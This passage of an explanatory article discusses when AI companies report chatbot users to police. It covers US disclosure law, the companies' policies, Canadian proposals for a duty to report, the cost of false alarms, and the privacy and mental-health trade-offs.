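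If the act covers chatbots, OpenAI's looser reading of "imminent" could cause legal trouble. A company can easily defend disclosing a threat to attack a sheriff's office now, but it would find it harder to argue that conversations seven months before an attack were an emergency that could not wait. Good faith might still be enough to protect it. Another exception covers messages that appear to concern a crime, but only if the provider came across them inadvertently, which a company that screens every conversation could hardly claim.

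The act also defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States. That definition may be why OpenAI took the Brazilian case to the FBI, and it could complicate the direct contacts with Canadian police that O'Leary promised Solomon.

Congress has imposed a reporting duty in one area, requiring providers to report any child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. That duty is much easier to define than one covering violent text, which may come from a killer, a novelist or someone going through a bad time, because the images are illegal whoever has them.

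The act includes a way to count some unfounded warnings. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2702*, the US attorney general must tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received content from through voluntary emergency disclosures, and summarise the reasons for disclosure in cases it closed without charges. The count leaves out disclosures made directly to a local sheriff. A case closed without charges isn't necessarily a false alarm, because a police visit may have stopped someone.

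### Three companies' policies

Well before the Tumbler Ridge case became public, OpenAI had acknowledged that it might report users to police. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes an earlier version of the policy, under which human reviewers could contact police about an imminent threat to others. OpenAI published a fuller account in April 2026. Reviewers who see signs of serious harm pass the case to a smaller group, which investigates further and uses structured criteria to assess the risk. Users can appeal a ban, but the policy doesn't describe a way to appeal a referral to police.

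Under its privacy policy, Anthropic may share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. That wording does not require the harm to be imminent or physical. Anthropic's policy on government requests is stricter. If an agency asks for data without valid legal process, Anthropic will disclose it only in an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death, and only if a prompt response may prevent that harm.

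Google's policy on government requests covers all its services, with no separate threshold for Gemini. Google may give information to an agency if it reasonably believes that this can prevent someone from dying or suffering serious physical harm, and its examples include bomb threats and school shootings. The policy mainly explains how Google responds to requests from authorities. A Gemini user could not learn from it what would lead Google's staff to contact the police without being asked.

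| Policy | When the company may tell the authorities | Must the danger be imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even without a stated target, means or time | Yes, but OpenAI says it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account |
| Anthropic, privacy policy | Disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property | No |
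| Anthropic, emergency requests from governments | A prompt answer may prevent physical harm or death | Yes |
| Google, all services | Disclosure can prevent death or serious physical harm | Not stated |

These differences in wording probably matter less than how reviewers apply the policies. OpenAI reversed its view of the same account without dropping the word "imminent". All three companies could report a user who threatened to release a toxin next week. They might well differ over a user who spent a month asking how to make one but threatened nobody, and neither that user nor the police could tell from the published policies whether each company would report the user.

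### Canadian proposals for a duty to report

Canadian privacy law does not require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. Eby called OpenAI's new commitments "cold comfort" and asked for a national standard with a minimum threshold for reporting. He argued that companies cannot be trusted to set their own thresholds, especially when they face no consequences for missing them. Solomon said several bills on AI safety were in preparation, including an update to the privacy law. He and Altman also reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should be told.

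Giansante argues for a legal duty to report by comparing AI companies with banks and health professionals. Banks must report transactions that may involve money laundering or terrorist financing, health professionals have duties to report dangerous patients, and neither group sets its own threshold for reporting. She rejects a proposal from two local chambers of commerce to ban under-16s from AI tools, because a ban would not specify what a company should do when it detects a dangerous user of any age.

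The comparison with health professionals is weaker than the one with banks. A psychiatrist has met the patient, can ask questions and has training in assessing risk, while OpenAI's reviewers have only text. Banks, like OpenAI, watch millions of strangers for rare signs of crime. But they tend to report too much, because regulators can punish them for a missed report but seldom for a needless one. In Canada their reports go to a specialised agency, which analyses them before passing anything to the police. AI companies would need a similar intermediary, and the panel of experts that Solomon discussed could do that job.

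A badly drafted reporting duty could swamp the police with raw classifier flags. To avoid this, a law could require a report only after trained reviewers had found a serious risk, and make the company record its reasons whenever it decided not to report. Such a law would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account if two reviewers did recommend a referral, and made it much harder for the company to overrule them without a good explanation. Unlike the incident-reporting laws in California and New York, it would also apply before anyone was hurt.

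### False alarms and the cost of a police visit

Even a sensible threshold will lead companies to report many harmless people, because a missed attack is so much worse than a false report. A company that wanted to keep the total harm as low as possible would refer a user if:

chance of an attack > cost of a false report ÷ (cost of a false report + harm a true report prevents)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that reporting a would-be attacker prevents, on average, 99 times as much harm as reporting a harmless user causes, after allowing for attacks that police fail to stop. The company should then report anyone with at least a 1% chance of attacking. Ninety-nine of every hundred users at that threshold would never have hurt anyone.

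The right threshold therefore depends on how police respond to a report. If they usually make an arrest and bring a felony charge, and this makes a false report five times as harmful, the threshold rises to nearly 5%. If they send someone trained in mental health to talk to the person, it could fall below 1%. OpenAI and Anthropic don't control how police respond, but they could ask police forces how they intend to handle referrals, and withhold doubtful ones from forces that treat every message as a crime.

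AI companies currently face more legal risk from not reporting a user than from reporting one by mistake. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits because it did not report a user, while a person reported by mistake may find it hard to win compensation from a provider that acted in good faith. Companies will probably respond by reporting more people, whether or not the extra reports prevent attacks.

### Privacy and people in distress

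Many people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. Lee County's sheriff, Carmine Marceno, said the Florida arrest showed that "you are never truly anonymous". Critics of reporting worry that users who believe this, including those who most need to talk to someone, will stop being honest with chatbots.

The companies refer only about one user in millions to police, but many more people lose some privacy. The software has to scan everyone's chats to find the dangerous ones, and because most flags are false, employees read the private conversations of many people whom the company never reports. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user data and binds them to confidentiality. These rules reduce the harm, but strangers still read users' private conversations.

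The argument about mental health is stronger. Someone who confides violent thoughts to a chatbot may be looking for a reason not to act on them. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may say nothing, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone else can steer them towards help. Armed officers can also make a crisis worse. But a company that never called the police would have to stay silent about the rare user who is about to kill, and few people would accept that after Tumbler Ridge.

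A company can also respond to a user without involving the police. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm users down and direct them to local helplines, and it may notify parents when a teenager with a linked account shows acute distress. In April it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify if the user seemed to need support. These measures suit a person in distress better than a police referral does, and they do much less harm if the company is wrong. They work badly for someone who is isolated or whose intended victims are family members, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed her mother and brother first.

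### Will dangerous users go elsewhere?

Wilkins suggests that Anthropic's vigilance may come too late, because users have a nearly endless choice of other chatbots. A person who fears a report can also switch to an open-weight model. If the most dangerous users are more likely to leave than those who are merely angry, a growing share of referrals to police will be false alarms.

The Tumbler Ridge case is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. After OpenAI banned the attacker, in effect telling her that someone had noticed, she opened another ChatGPT account, though she may have used other tools as well. People who plan attacks do not always take sensible precautions, as Livelsberger's ChatGPT questions before the Las Vegas explosion also suggest. A careful weapons team would be much more likely to switch to other tools, and the Yemen missile engineers had already built tools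 that worked without Claude.

Banning a user without telling the police may be the worst option. The user learns that the company is watching, the company loses sight of the user, and the police, who could still act, know nothing. OpenAI can reduce this risk by getting better at spotting banned users who return, as O'Leary promised. For the few users whom reviewers believe capable of killing, it could also contact the police before closing the account, so that the ban does not alert the user months before the police know.
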